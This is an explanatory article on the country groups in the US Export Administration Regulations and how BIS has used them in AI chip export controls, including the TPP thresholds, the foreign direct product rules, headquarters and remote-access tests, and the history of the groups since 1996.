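# Country groups in US export regulations and their use in AI chip controls

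## How US export licensing works and where country groups enter

Country groups are lists of countries in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. Most of the groups are named with a letter and a number. For example, A:5 covers close partners of the United States, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. For more than two decades, BIS used the groups mainly to decide which shipments could skip the licensing process. Since late 2023, it has also used them to decide where an advanced AI chip needs a license.

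BIS first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and soon added Macau. A year later it extended the license requirement to countries in three of the groups, and to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide license requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The rescinding rule also imposed chip license requirements on five named countries, regardless of their group.

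A license is government permission for a particular transaction, and most US exports don't need one. An exporter can follow the 29 steps in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* to find out whether a shipment does. The exporter first has to determine whether the EAR cover the item. If they do, the license requirement depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. It can also depend on related conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. If a license is required, the exporter then checks whether a license exception removes the need to apply.

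### Which items the EAR cover

The EAR apply to items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world. They do not cover items that only another agency controls, such as the many weapons under the State Department's control, or most published information. An exporter whose item and activity are outside the EAR has no obligations under them.

US export regulations continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. An "export" is a shipment out of the United States, a "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A data center in Malaysia may therefore need a US license to sell its chips to a neighboring firm, even though the chips stay in Malaysia.

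If controlled US content exceeds a set share of a foreign-made product's value, 25 percent for most destinations, the EAR apply to the whole product. Below this *de minimis* level, the EAR may still cover the product because of how it was made.

The foreign direct product rule extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some items made outside the United States. It matters a great deal for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The rule covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also covers the item if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of US technology or software. In a chip factory, a major component usually means a production machine. Advanced factories depend on American machines and American design software, so a chip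 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sends straight to Singapore comes under the EAR without entering the United States.

The EAR contain several versions of the rule, each with its own conditions about the product and sometimes about the destination or buyer. The version for advanced computing items applies to all destinations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs a license. A chip going from Taiwan to Germany is subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a license depends on the remaining questions.

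### Classification and the AI chip entries

The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number, or ECCN, and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The digits 090 fall in the range for national security controls, although the most important license requirement for these chips is based on "regional stability". Items under the EAR that have no entry are classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS to do it, but they remain responsible for mistakes.

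ECCN 3A090 sorts chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the advertised figure in trillions of operations per second already equals 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip has several processing units, their results are added together, and the highest result counts if it can work at several bit lengths.

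Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, makes a convenient example. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is again 4,992. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros, but TPP uses the ordinary "dense" figure. The A100's successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

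The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimeters. Without a density test, a company could split one large processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and connect them in the data center. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
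| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The chip is just over both 3A090.a limits. Neither paragraph applies to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, which exempts most gaming graphics cards.

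Buyers usually receive chips inside larger products. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain 3A090 chips, and its .a and .b paragraphs correspond to those of 3A090. Some of these products are classified under other ECCNs because of another feature. A server with encryption functions, for example, may fall under 5A002 or 5A992. The October 2022 controls covered such products with a general phrase about any other listed item that met the same performance limits. BIS (2023) replaced the phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs, such as 5A002.z, so that exporters could see from the classification whether the chip controls applied. The term "advanced computing items" covers all of these entries.

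### The Country Chart and the country groups

After identifying the item's ECCN, the exporter checks the destination. The EAR contain two country lists that are easy to confuse. The Commerce Country Chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. An X where the row and column meet means that the item needs a license for that destination. The country groups are in a separate table in another part of the regulations, where an X means only that a country belongs to a group.

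BIS explains how to use the chart with a hypothetical example. An item worth $10,000, classified under the fictional ECCN 2A000, is being shipped to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, so the shipment needs a license on national security grounds.

The exporter then looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without a license under certain conditions. The made-up entry allows the exception for low-value shipments, LVS, up to $5,000. It also allows the exception GBS, which depends on the destination's country group. GBS covers goods that need a license only for national security reasons and are going to a country in Group B, which includes most of the world. Chad is in Group B, so the exporter can ship without applying for a license.

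According to the training site Learn Export Compliance, country groups are used primarily to determine whether a license exception is available, and secondarily to identify countries of concern, which sometimes triggers extra license requirements based on end use. A country's group therefore mattered mostly after the Commerce Country Chart had shown that an item needed a license.

Exporters find the regional stability license requirement for ECCN 3A090 in § 742.6 of the EAR, not in a column of the Country Chart. In 2023, BIS applied the requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring the requirement for the three D groups.

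BIS had drawn up the D groups for other purposes, with D:1 reflecting general national security concerns and D:4 reflecting concern about missile technology. Neither measures the risk that a country will pass AI chips to China. Writing the groups into the chip rule gave BIS a ready-made list of dozens of countries. But now when BIS moves a country between groups, perhaps to open up license exceptions for other goods, it can also change the rules for AI chips unless it writes the rule to prevent this.

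### Destination, end user and end use

A license requirement can also depend on who the recipient is or what it plans to do with the chips. Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sells 3,000 A100s to a data center in Frankfurt. The distributor needs no license because Germany is in Group A:5, the buyer is a German company with a German parent, and the buyer will use the chips for its own engineering work.

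If the same chips go to Shanghai instead, the distributor needs a license because China is in the D groups. This is a destination-based control, so the requirement doesn't depend on who the buyer is. It would apply even to a German carmaker's own factory in Shanghai.

Now suppose the chips do go to Frankfurt, but the buyer is the German subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shanghai. The distributor again needs a license, this time because of who the buyer is. This rule is an end-user control in § 744.23 of the EAR, and it took effect on November 17, 2023, according to BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 (BIS 2026). End-user controls can also cover particular firms and people, such as those on BIS's Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license.

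In the last variation, the Frankfurt buyer is German and has a German parent, but it rents all 3,000 chips over the internet to an AI company in Shanghai. Although the chips stay in Germany and the buyer still owns them, the distributor needs a license if it knows about the rental, because of how the chips will be used. This end-use control dates from November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, and 3,000 A100s total almost 15 million.

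Destination-based controls are comparatively simple to enforce because shipping papers state where goods are going, but those papers do not show who will rent a data center's computers a year later. The remote-access rule therefore depends on the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. BIS has long given general guidance on this standard. An exporter may normally rely on what a customer says, but must look into "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the customer's needs or a customer who declines installation that would normally come with the purchase. Companies also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will end up. Even so, a seller who sees no warning signs generally has no duty to investigate, and a middleman can try to make sure that none appear.

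Whether an exporter can use a license exception also depends on the type of control. Exceptions mainly apply to license requirements based on the item and its destination. For most end-use and end-user controls, an exporter can use an exception only if the part of the EAR that contains the control specifically allows it, and often it does not. No exception overcomes a denial order, which is an order from BIS barring a named person from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

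### Applying for a license

An exporter who needs a license and cannot use a license exception must apply to BIS. For AI chips, the application must include a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on that order. According to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants must also state the total TPP of the proposed shipment, so BIS can see how much computing power it is approving.

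BIS judges applications under a license review policy, which it publishes for each type of control. Under a presumption of approval, applicants can expect a license unless something is wrong, and under a presumption of denial, they can expect a refusal. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS can change the review policy without changing the license requirement, and the practical effect may be as large as if it had changed the requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau of certain chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for these chips but now had some prospect of getting one.

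## The country groups column by column, and how they were built from 1996 to 2021

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists all of the country groups. Part 740 of the EAR covers license exceptions. Groups A, D and E are tables in which each row is a country and each numbered column is a separate group. A country can have an X in several columns. Group B is a plain list, and Group C is empty. Exporters can also look up a single country in BIS's online tool, *Interactive Country Groups*.

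The country counts below come from the supplement as it stood in August 2026.

| Group | Countries | Who decides membership | Main effect for an exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:1 Wassenaar Arrangement | 40 | The arrangement's members, with exclusions by BIS | No license for many items with milder national security controls |
| A:2 Missile Technology Control Regime | 34 | The regime's members, with an exclusion by BIS | Keeps some license exceptions available |
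| A:3 Australia Group | 42 | The group's members | No license for many chemical and biological items |
| A:4 Nuclear Suppliers Group | 45 | The group's members, with exclusions by BIS | No license for many nuclear-related items |
| A:5 Close partners | 38 | BIS | Broad use of the exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) |
| A:6 Other partners | 8 | BIS | Narrower use of STA |
| B Default group | 173 | BIS | Opens the exceptions LVS, GBS and TSR |
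| C Reserved | 0 | – | None |
| D:1 National security | 24 | BIS | Closes or limits many exceptions and tightens license review |
| D:2 Nuclear | 10 | BIS | Adds license requirements and limits on nuclear-related support |
| D:3 Chemical and biological | 36 | BIS | Limits exceptions for chemical and biological items |
| D:4 Missile technology | 21 | BIS | Adds controls on missile and drone projects |
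| D:5 US arms embargoes | 22 | State Department | Brings arms embargo policy into the licensing of military and space items |
| E:1 State sponsors of terrorism | 3 | State Department designates, BIS updates the table | Closes most exceptions and lowers the *de minimis* level |
| E:2 Unilateral embargo | 1 (Cuba) | US embargo policy, BIS updates the table | Similar to E:1 |

### A:1 to A:4: the export control regimes

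The first four columns of Group A correspond to international export control regimes, which are informal groups of governments that agree on lists of sensitive items and promise to control them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and large drones. The Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods.

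Each regime's members decide which countries to admit, but BIS decides which members get an X. According to the footnotes, BIS leaves Malta, Russia and Ukraine out of A:1, Russia out of A:2, and China, Russia and Belarus out of A:4. China is therefore a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but is not in A:4, the country group named after that regime.

Countries in these groups often have fewer X's, which mark license requirements, in their rows of the Commerce Country Chart. Some of the chart's rows appear in BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024). Türkiye is in all four groups and Eswatini is in none. Eswatini has an X in the second national security column, the second chemical and biological column and the first nuclear column, while Türkiye has no X in any of these. A machine tool controlled only under the second, milder national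 security column would need a license for Eswatini but could go to Türkiye without one.

### A:5 and A:6: partners eligible for STA

BIS uses A:5 and A:6, which do not correspond to any international body, to decide where exporters can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). To use STA, the exporter must tell the buyer how the item is classified, obtain a written statement from the buyer and keep records.

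A:5 includes Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. For exports to these countries, STA can waive license requirements based on national security, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear nonproliferation, regional stability, crime control and a small category called "significant items". But an exporter can send military items to an A:5 country under STA only if the US government has already approved the buyer and the other parties on a license or similar authorization.

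The eight A:6 members are Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. For these countries, STA covers only items with national security controls, and the control list excludes some of the more sensitive ones. BIS added the newest A:5 member, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in July 2026 but limited STA there to approved buyers.

### How A:1 and A:5 differ: the drone rule of January 2026

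A:1 and A:5 are easy to confuse because their members are almost the same. In January 2026, every A:5 country was also in A:1, and the only other foreign countries in A:1 were Mexico and South Africa. But the two groups have different legal effects, and BIS used both in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026).

Before this rule, exporters typically needed a license to ship the drones it covers anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS moved one class, civilian drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, to the less restrictive national security column of the Country Chart. That column doesn't require a license for A:1 countries, so exporters can now ship these drones there without a license or a license exception.

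BIS kept missile technology controls on larger civilian drones but made the drones eligible for STA when they go to A:5 countries. The controls apply to drones that can fly at least 300 kilometers or spray from a tank of more than 20 liters. Drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers are still ineligible for STA.

Suppose an American company sells a small camera drone and a large crop sprayer to a farm in Japan. The drone needs no license. The sprayer does, but if the company completes the paperwork, it can use STA instead of applying for one. If the farm is in Mexico, the drone still needs no license because Mexico is in A:1. But Mexico is in A:6 rather than A:5, so the company has to apply for a license for the sprayer.

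### B and D:1: the basic division

Group B includes both Germany and Somalia, so membership does not indicate a close relationship with the United States. Exports to Group B countries can qualify for LVS and GBS, the two license exceptions in the Chad example, and for TSR, which covers certain technology and software if the recipient promises in writing not to pass them on improperly.

The 24 members of D:1 include China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Armenia. No country is in both B and D:1, and the only countries in the supplement in neither are Cuba, Iran and Syria, which are in Group E. Countries sometimes move between B and D:1, and BIS described what such a move changes in *Revisions to Country Group Designations for Venezuela* (2019).

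When a country moves from Group B to D:1, exporters can no longer use license exceptions LVS, GBS and TSR for shipments there. They also face new limits on seven other exceptions, including those for temporary exports, spare parts, baggage and encryption products. For items with national security controls, BIS's general policy is to approve a license application if the item is for civilian use or would otherwise make no significant contribution to the country's military potential. For some D:1 countries, including China, BIS applies a stricter policy and also considers the risk of diversion to military users.

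D:1 membership can create license requirements as well. Exporters need a license for certain microprocessors if they know that the chips are for a military use or user in a D:1 country. The national security foreign direct product rule also brings some foreign-made goods under the EAR when they are going to a D:1 country. BIS had therefore used country groups to impose controls, including some on chips, well before the AI chip rules, although on a much smaller scale.

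### D:2, D:3 and D:4: weapons proliferation

The next three columns of Group D reflect concerns about specific kinds of weapons. Exporters need licenses to send an additional set of nuclear-related items to countries in D:2. US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies, may also need a license to support nuclear weapons work there, even if they export nothing. D:3 limits license exceptions for items under chemical and biological controls, and a country in D:3 may also have an additional X in the Country Chart.

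D:4 works mainly through end-use controls. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will go into certain missiles or drones in a D:4 country, including those with a range of at least 300 kilometers. D:4 also restricts license exceptions. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains, for example, that until the UAE left the group in July 2026, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at a defense trade show there.

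Many members of these groups are US partners. Taiwan is in D:3, Israel is in all three, and Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Jordan and Egypt are in D:3 and D:4. Of the 21 countries in D:4, 13 are in the Middle East. Membership had modest consequences for most kinds of trade, because the same countries are also in Group B and exporters could use its exceptions. Membership in D:4 mattered much more once BIS included that group in the chip license requirement.

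### D:5 and the State Department's embargo list

The State Department decides which countries belong in D:5. It regulates weapons exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and section 126.1 (22 CFR 126.1) lists the countries to which it generally doesn't allow them. BIS copies that list into D:5. Under a note to the table, State's list controls if the two differ.

The group applies mainly to less sensitive military items and spacecraft, which BIS rather than State licenses. BIS reviews applications to send these to a D:5 country under State's embargo policy, and most license exceptions are unavailable. There is no *de minimis* allowance for military content, so a foreign-made product with any amount of it needs a license for a D:5 destination. Other parts of the EAR also use D:5. For example, storing encrypted technical data on foreign servers generally doesn't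 count as an export, unless a company intentionally stores it in a D:5 country.

Because State's list prevails, BIS's table can be out of date without affecting the law. State added Russia to its embargo list in March 2021, but BIS did not enter Russia in D:5 until it issued its sanctions rule after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. State suspended Cyprus's embargo status for a year from October 2023, but BIS did not remove the outdated X until May 2024. If State had let the suspension lapse, Cyprus would have returned to D:5 without any action by BIS.

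The chip rules use D:5 to classify both destinations and buyers' headquarters, so a State Department decision on an arms embargo can now change who needs a license for AI chips.

An arms embargo can add a country to D:5, as it did with Nicaragua. On March 15, 2024, State put Nicaragua under an arms embargo, and on the same day BIS's *Revisions To Export, Reexport, and Transfer (In-Country) Controls for Nicaragua* (2024) added it to D:5 and moved it from B to D:1. BIS gave as its reasons human rights abuses by President Daniel Ortega's government and its military ties with Russia, not AI chips. Nicaragua had not been in any D group before, so the chip license requirement had not applied to it. From that day, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Nicaragua or to a company headquartered in Nicaragua but located elsewhere.

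Cambodia, by contrast, left D:5, with only a partial effect on chips. The State Department lifted its embargo in a rule of November 7, 2025, citing Cambodia's pursuit of peace and its renewed defense cooperation with the United States. BIS deleted Cambodia's X from D:5 on February 3, 2026, explaining in *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) that the X had already lost its effect when State changed the list.

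Cambodia is still in D:1, so shipments of advanced AI chips to Phnom Penh still need a license. But the headquarters test depends on D:5. After November 7, a company's headquarters in Cambodia was no longer a reason to require a license for chips sent to its data center in Thailand. The State Department had made this change for reasons unrelated to data centers.

### Group E: terrorism and embargoes

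E:1 contains Iran, North Korea and Syria, and E:2 contains only Cuba. Most license exceptions are unavailable for these countries. The EAR also apply to a foreign-made product going to them if more than 10 percent of its value is controlled US content, instead of the usual 25 percent. Group E adds little to the chip controls because all four countries are in D:5 and other parts of the EAR already impose embargoes or very broad license requirements on them.

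A note under D:5 makes the State Department's list prevail, but Group E has no such note. Cuba was in both E:1 and E:2 until 2015, when the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The State Department put Cuba back on the list in January 2021, but BIS's table still shows it only in E:2.

### Countries in several groups

Text copies of the supplement often lose their column alignment, making it hard to tell which group each X belongs to. The columns are clear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024), the official edition of January 1, 2024. The entries for these six places have not changed since then.

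| Country or territory | Group A | Group B | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | No | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 |
| Macau | None | No | D:1, D:3, D:4 |
| Israel | A:6 | Yes | D:2, D:3, D:4 |
| Taiwan | A:6 | Yes | D:3 |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Yes | D:3, D:4 |
| Singapore | A:6 | Yes | None |

An exporter has to find the groups that a particular rule mentions and ignore the rest, because the groups do not add up to an overall rating. For a shipment to Israel, the exporter might be able to use STA because of A:6 or GBS because of B, but would have to check the missile restrictions because of D:4.

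Some rules deal directly with overlaps between groups. License Exception ACE covers certain cybersecurity tools and generally excludes government users in Group D countries, but national computer emergency teams in Group D countries that are also in A:6 can receive the tools to respond to an attack. Only Israel and Taiwan are currently in both groups. In the January 2024 edition, Cyprus was also in both, as a partner in A:6 and an embargoed country in D:5.

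Macau is a special administrative region of China, but it has its own entry and, unlike mainland China, is not in D:5. A chip rule that mentioned only D:5 would therefore miss companies headquartered in Macau, which is why BIS's headquarters test refers to "Macau or" a D:5 country.

Saudi Arabia and Singapore are both US partners. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 but not D:1 or D:5, while Singapore is in no D group. As a result, when BIS extended the chip license requirement in 2023, the new rule covered Saudi Arabia but not Singapore, although Singapore is a far larger center for trade in electronics.

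### From the Cold War to 2012

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It dissolved on March 31, 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994). The bureau, renamed BIS in 2002, then began rewriting the EAR. Its proposal in the Federal Register (1995) included new country groups to "better reflect post-Cold War circumstances".

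The Bureau of Export Administration published the rewritten regulations on March 25, 1996. Exporters could use either the old or the new version for most of that year, but the bureau's *Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1996) made the new one mandatory from December 31.

Parts of the Cold War system survived the rewrite. Column A:1, which had no label, originally consisted of the former CoCom members, with a footnote for eight "cooperating countries" such as Sweden and Switzerland. For 21 years after CoCom dissolved, its membership continued to affect which exports needed a license, until BIS replaced the CoCom members with the Wassenaar states through *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).

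A country's grouping can change greatly over time. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2004), India was in Group D, and a footnote named the Agni and Prithvi missiles and several Indian satellite launchers as projects of concern. By 2014 India was in A:2 and A:6, and it is now in A:5. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were still in Group D at the start of 2004, a few months before they joined NATO.

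Other entries have barely changed. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain each had two Xs in Group D in 2004 and have two today. When BIS brought these countries under the chip rules, it therefore relied on a judgment about missiles and chemical weapons that was at least two decades old.

### The export reforms and the changes of 2019 and 2020

A:5, A:6 and D:5 date from the Export Control Reform Initiative under President Barack Obama. The reform moved many less sensitive military items, especially parts, from the State Department's control to BIS's. BIS began carrying it out with *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013). Since BIS was now licensing military goods, it needed a group that matched the arms embargoes. It also needed to ease trade in these goods with allies, and it used STA, which it had created in 2011, to do this.

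BIS added the new columns to *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* between the January 2012 and January 2014 editions. In the 2014 edition, D:5 included Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Fiji, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, all of which have since been removed. The United States ended its embargo on Vietnam in 2016. If it had not, the 2023 headquarters test would have applied to every Vietnamese company in the world.

Venezuela was in both B and D:5 for several years, so exporters could use Group B exceptions for a country under an arms embargo. BIS ended this on May 24, 2019, when it removed Venezuela from B and added it to D:1 through D:4. It cited the arrival of foreign military personnel and equipment and Venezuela's growing dependence on countries in D:3 and Group E. BIS also had to add Xs to Venezuela's row in the Country Chart, because changing a country's group does not automatically change the chart.

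In February 2020 BIS announced a review of all the country groups and made its first changes in *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* (2020). It moved Yemen from B to D:1 because of the risk that US goods would be diverted during its war. It removed Russia from A:2 and A:4 and added it to D:2 and D:4, although Russia remained a member of the missile and nuclear regimes. BIS complained that Russia had not let it check US goods before and after shipment. It introduced a presumption of denial for items with chemical, biological, nuclear or missile controls, with an exception for some space cooperation. It also mentioned Russia's use of a nerve agent against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain in 2018.

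BIS eased controls on three other countries on December 28, 2020. It moved Ukraine from D:1 to B, noting that Ukraine belonged to all four export control regimes, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends Country Groups for Ukraine, Mexico and Cyprus* (2020). As a result, BIS began reviewing applications to export items controlled for national security reasons to Ukraine under a general policy of approval instead of case by case, according to *Export Controls on Three Countries Eased* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also added Mexico and Cyprus to A:6, which made STA available for some exports to Mexico.

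BIS described the February 2020 rule as the start of a larger effort to restructure the groups, but no new structure has followed, and the supplement still has the same columns as in 2014. In December 2020, BIS made one more change that affected the later chip controls. It removed Hong Kong, which had been a separate destination in A:6 and B, from the supplement and began treating it as part of China, while Macau kept its own entry.

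## October 2022 to September 2023: chip controls that named only China and Macau

The first published US rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), named only China in its license requirement for advanced chips, instead of using country groups. BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and added Macau three months later. For about a year, exporters could send the same chips to most other countries without a license, even if the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

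### The October 2022 rule

From October 21, 2022, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China or to transfer the chips within China. The control list entry for the chips, 3A090, named China directly, whereas most entries refer to a column of the Country Chart. Separate anti-terrorism controls covered the chips going to Iran, North Korea or Syria.

BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. It also closed most license exceptions but left a few, such as those for shipments to US government agencies and repairs to equipment already lawfully in China. BIS expected the requirement to produce about 1,600 additional license applications a year.

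The stated purpose of the controls was to limit China's access to computing power for military modernization and surveillance. BIS cited the use of this computing power in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, in electronic warfare and military planning, and in AI tools for monitoring Chinese citizens. The license requirement also covered civilian buyers. BIS later told commenters that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industries, made it hard to identify purely civilian transactions. One commenter objected that China's military systems mostly used older chips made in China. BIS agreed that some did but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

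The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations, a measure similar to today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a slow connection can hold back a fast chip.

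Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and has a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions, as did the faster H100. Nvidia then made the A800, a version of the A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800. Digitimes describes both as alternatives that Nvidia offered in China without needing a license. In 2023 BIS concluded that some chips below the original limits were nearly as useful for training AI models as the controlled ones, and replaced the connection speed condition with the current limits on TPP and performance density.

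### A foreign direct product rule that depended on the destination

To reach chips made in Taiwan, BIS created a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. The rule had two parts, and it covered a chip only if the chip met both.

The first part was the usual test of whether the chip, or the plant that made it, was a product of certain US technology or software. The second part was whether someone in the transaction had "knowledge" that the chip was destined for China, or that it would go into a computer or component destined for China. BIS excluded components and computers classified as EAR99.

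Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sold A100s to a company in Singapore. If the distributor knew that the buyer would build them into servers for Shanghai, the chips were subject to the EAR and the sale needed a license. If the servers were staying in Singapore, the new rule did not apply, and the chips might be outside the EAR altogether unless they had passed through the United States or another provision covered them.

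A chip's legal status could therefore change several sales after it left the factory. To help companies keep track, BIS published a model certificate that a supplier could sign to state that an item would be subject to the EAR if it later went to China. The certificate was voluntary, and BIS warned that it did not replace checking the customer.

The October rule was stricter for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. For these organizations, BIS extended the EAR to a wider range of foreign-made goods, regardless of destination, and required a license if one of the 28 was a party to the transaction.

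### Early uses of country groups and headquarters

Country groups played a small part in the October 2022 rule, mainly in the review of license applications for chip factories. Besides AI chips, the rule covered machines and other items for making advanced chips in China. BIS normally reviewed applications for these items under a presumption of denial also. But it promised case-by-case review if the end user in China was headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country, taking into account the level of the technology and the factory's customers and compliance plans.

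Samsung, for example, has a memory chip factory in Xi'an, and TSMC has a factory in Nanjing. Because South Korea is in A:5 and Taiwan is in A:6, both companies had a chance of getting a license to import new equipment, while a Chinese-owned factory making the same chips would probably be refused. BIS had created these groups for License Exception STA, but here it used them to decide which companies to trust inside China.

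BIS's press release of October 7, 2022 described this as a distinction between facilities owned by Chinese entities and those owned by multinationals, but the regulations did not treat all multinationals alike. A multinational from Malaysia, which is in neither A:5 nor A:6, faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

The more lenient review did not extend to AI chips. If a German carmaker wanted A100s for its own factory in Shanghai, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, even though Germany is in A:5.

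| Item and buyer under the October 2022 rule | License needed | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| A100s for a Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A100s for a German company's factory in Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chipmaking machine for a Chinese-owned factory in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| The same machine for a South Korean company's factory in China | Yes | Case by case |
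| A100s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | No | None |

BIS also used the groups in a temporary general license, a standing permission with an expiry date. Many companies sent chips to China only for assembly, testing or distribution, and then sold them elsewhere. The license let them continue from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023, unless they were headquartered in D:1, D:5 or Group E. This excluded companies headquartered in Vietnam, which is in D:1, although the October rule was not aimed at Vietnam. Companies that used the license had to record where the recipient in China had its headquarters.

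Another provision depended on where a chip's designer was headquartered. Chinese companies often design chips and pay foreign factories to make them. Under the October rule, a company headquartered in China could need a US license to send the production technology for an advanced AI chip from China to a factory anywhere in the world. The requirement applied if the technology was the direct product of certain software subject to the EAR, which is likely when a designer uses American design tools. BIS justified the requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese entities had been diverted to support China's military. It advised factories to confirm that the designer had the license, because the EAR prohibit companies from working with technology they know was exported illegally.

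In 2022, BIS already considered where companies were headquartered, but only for particular purposes. No general rule required a license for AI chips just because the buyer's parent company was Chinese.

### Why BIS added Macau

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the October 2022 controls to Macau, effective January 17, 2023. BIS reasoned that because Macau is a special administrative region of China, controlled items exported there might be moved to the mainland. It also cited China's heavy investment in a special economic zone for semiconductor development in Macau. BIS described such diversion as a potential risk and cited no actual case.

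The October rule had not covered Macau because the EAR treat it as a separate destination from China. License requirements for China already applied to Hong Kong because BIS had treated it as part of China since December 2020. BIS explicitly chose to keep Macau's separate status, noting that US policy supports Macau's autonomy under the "One Country, Two Systems" framework and rests on a 1999 law, the US-Macau Policy Act.

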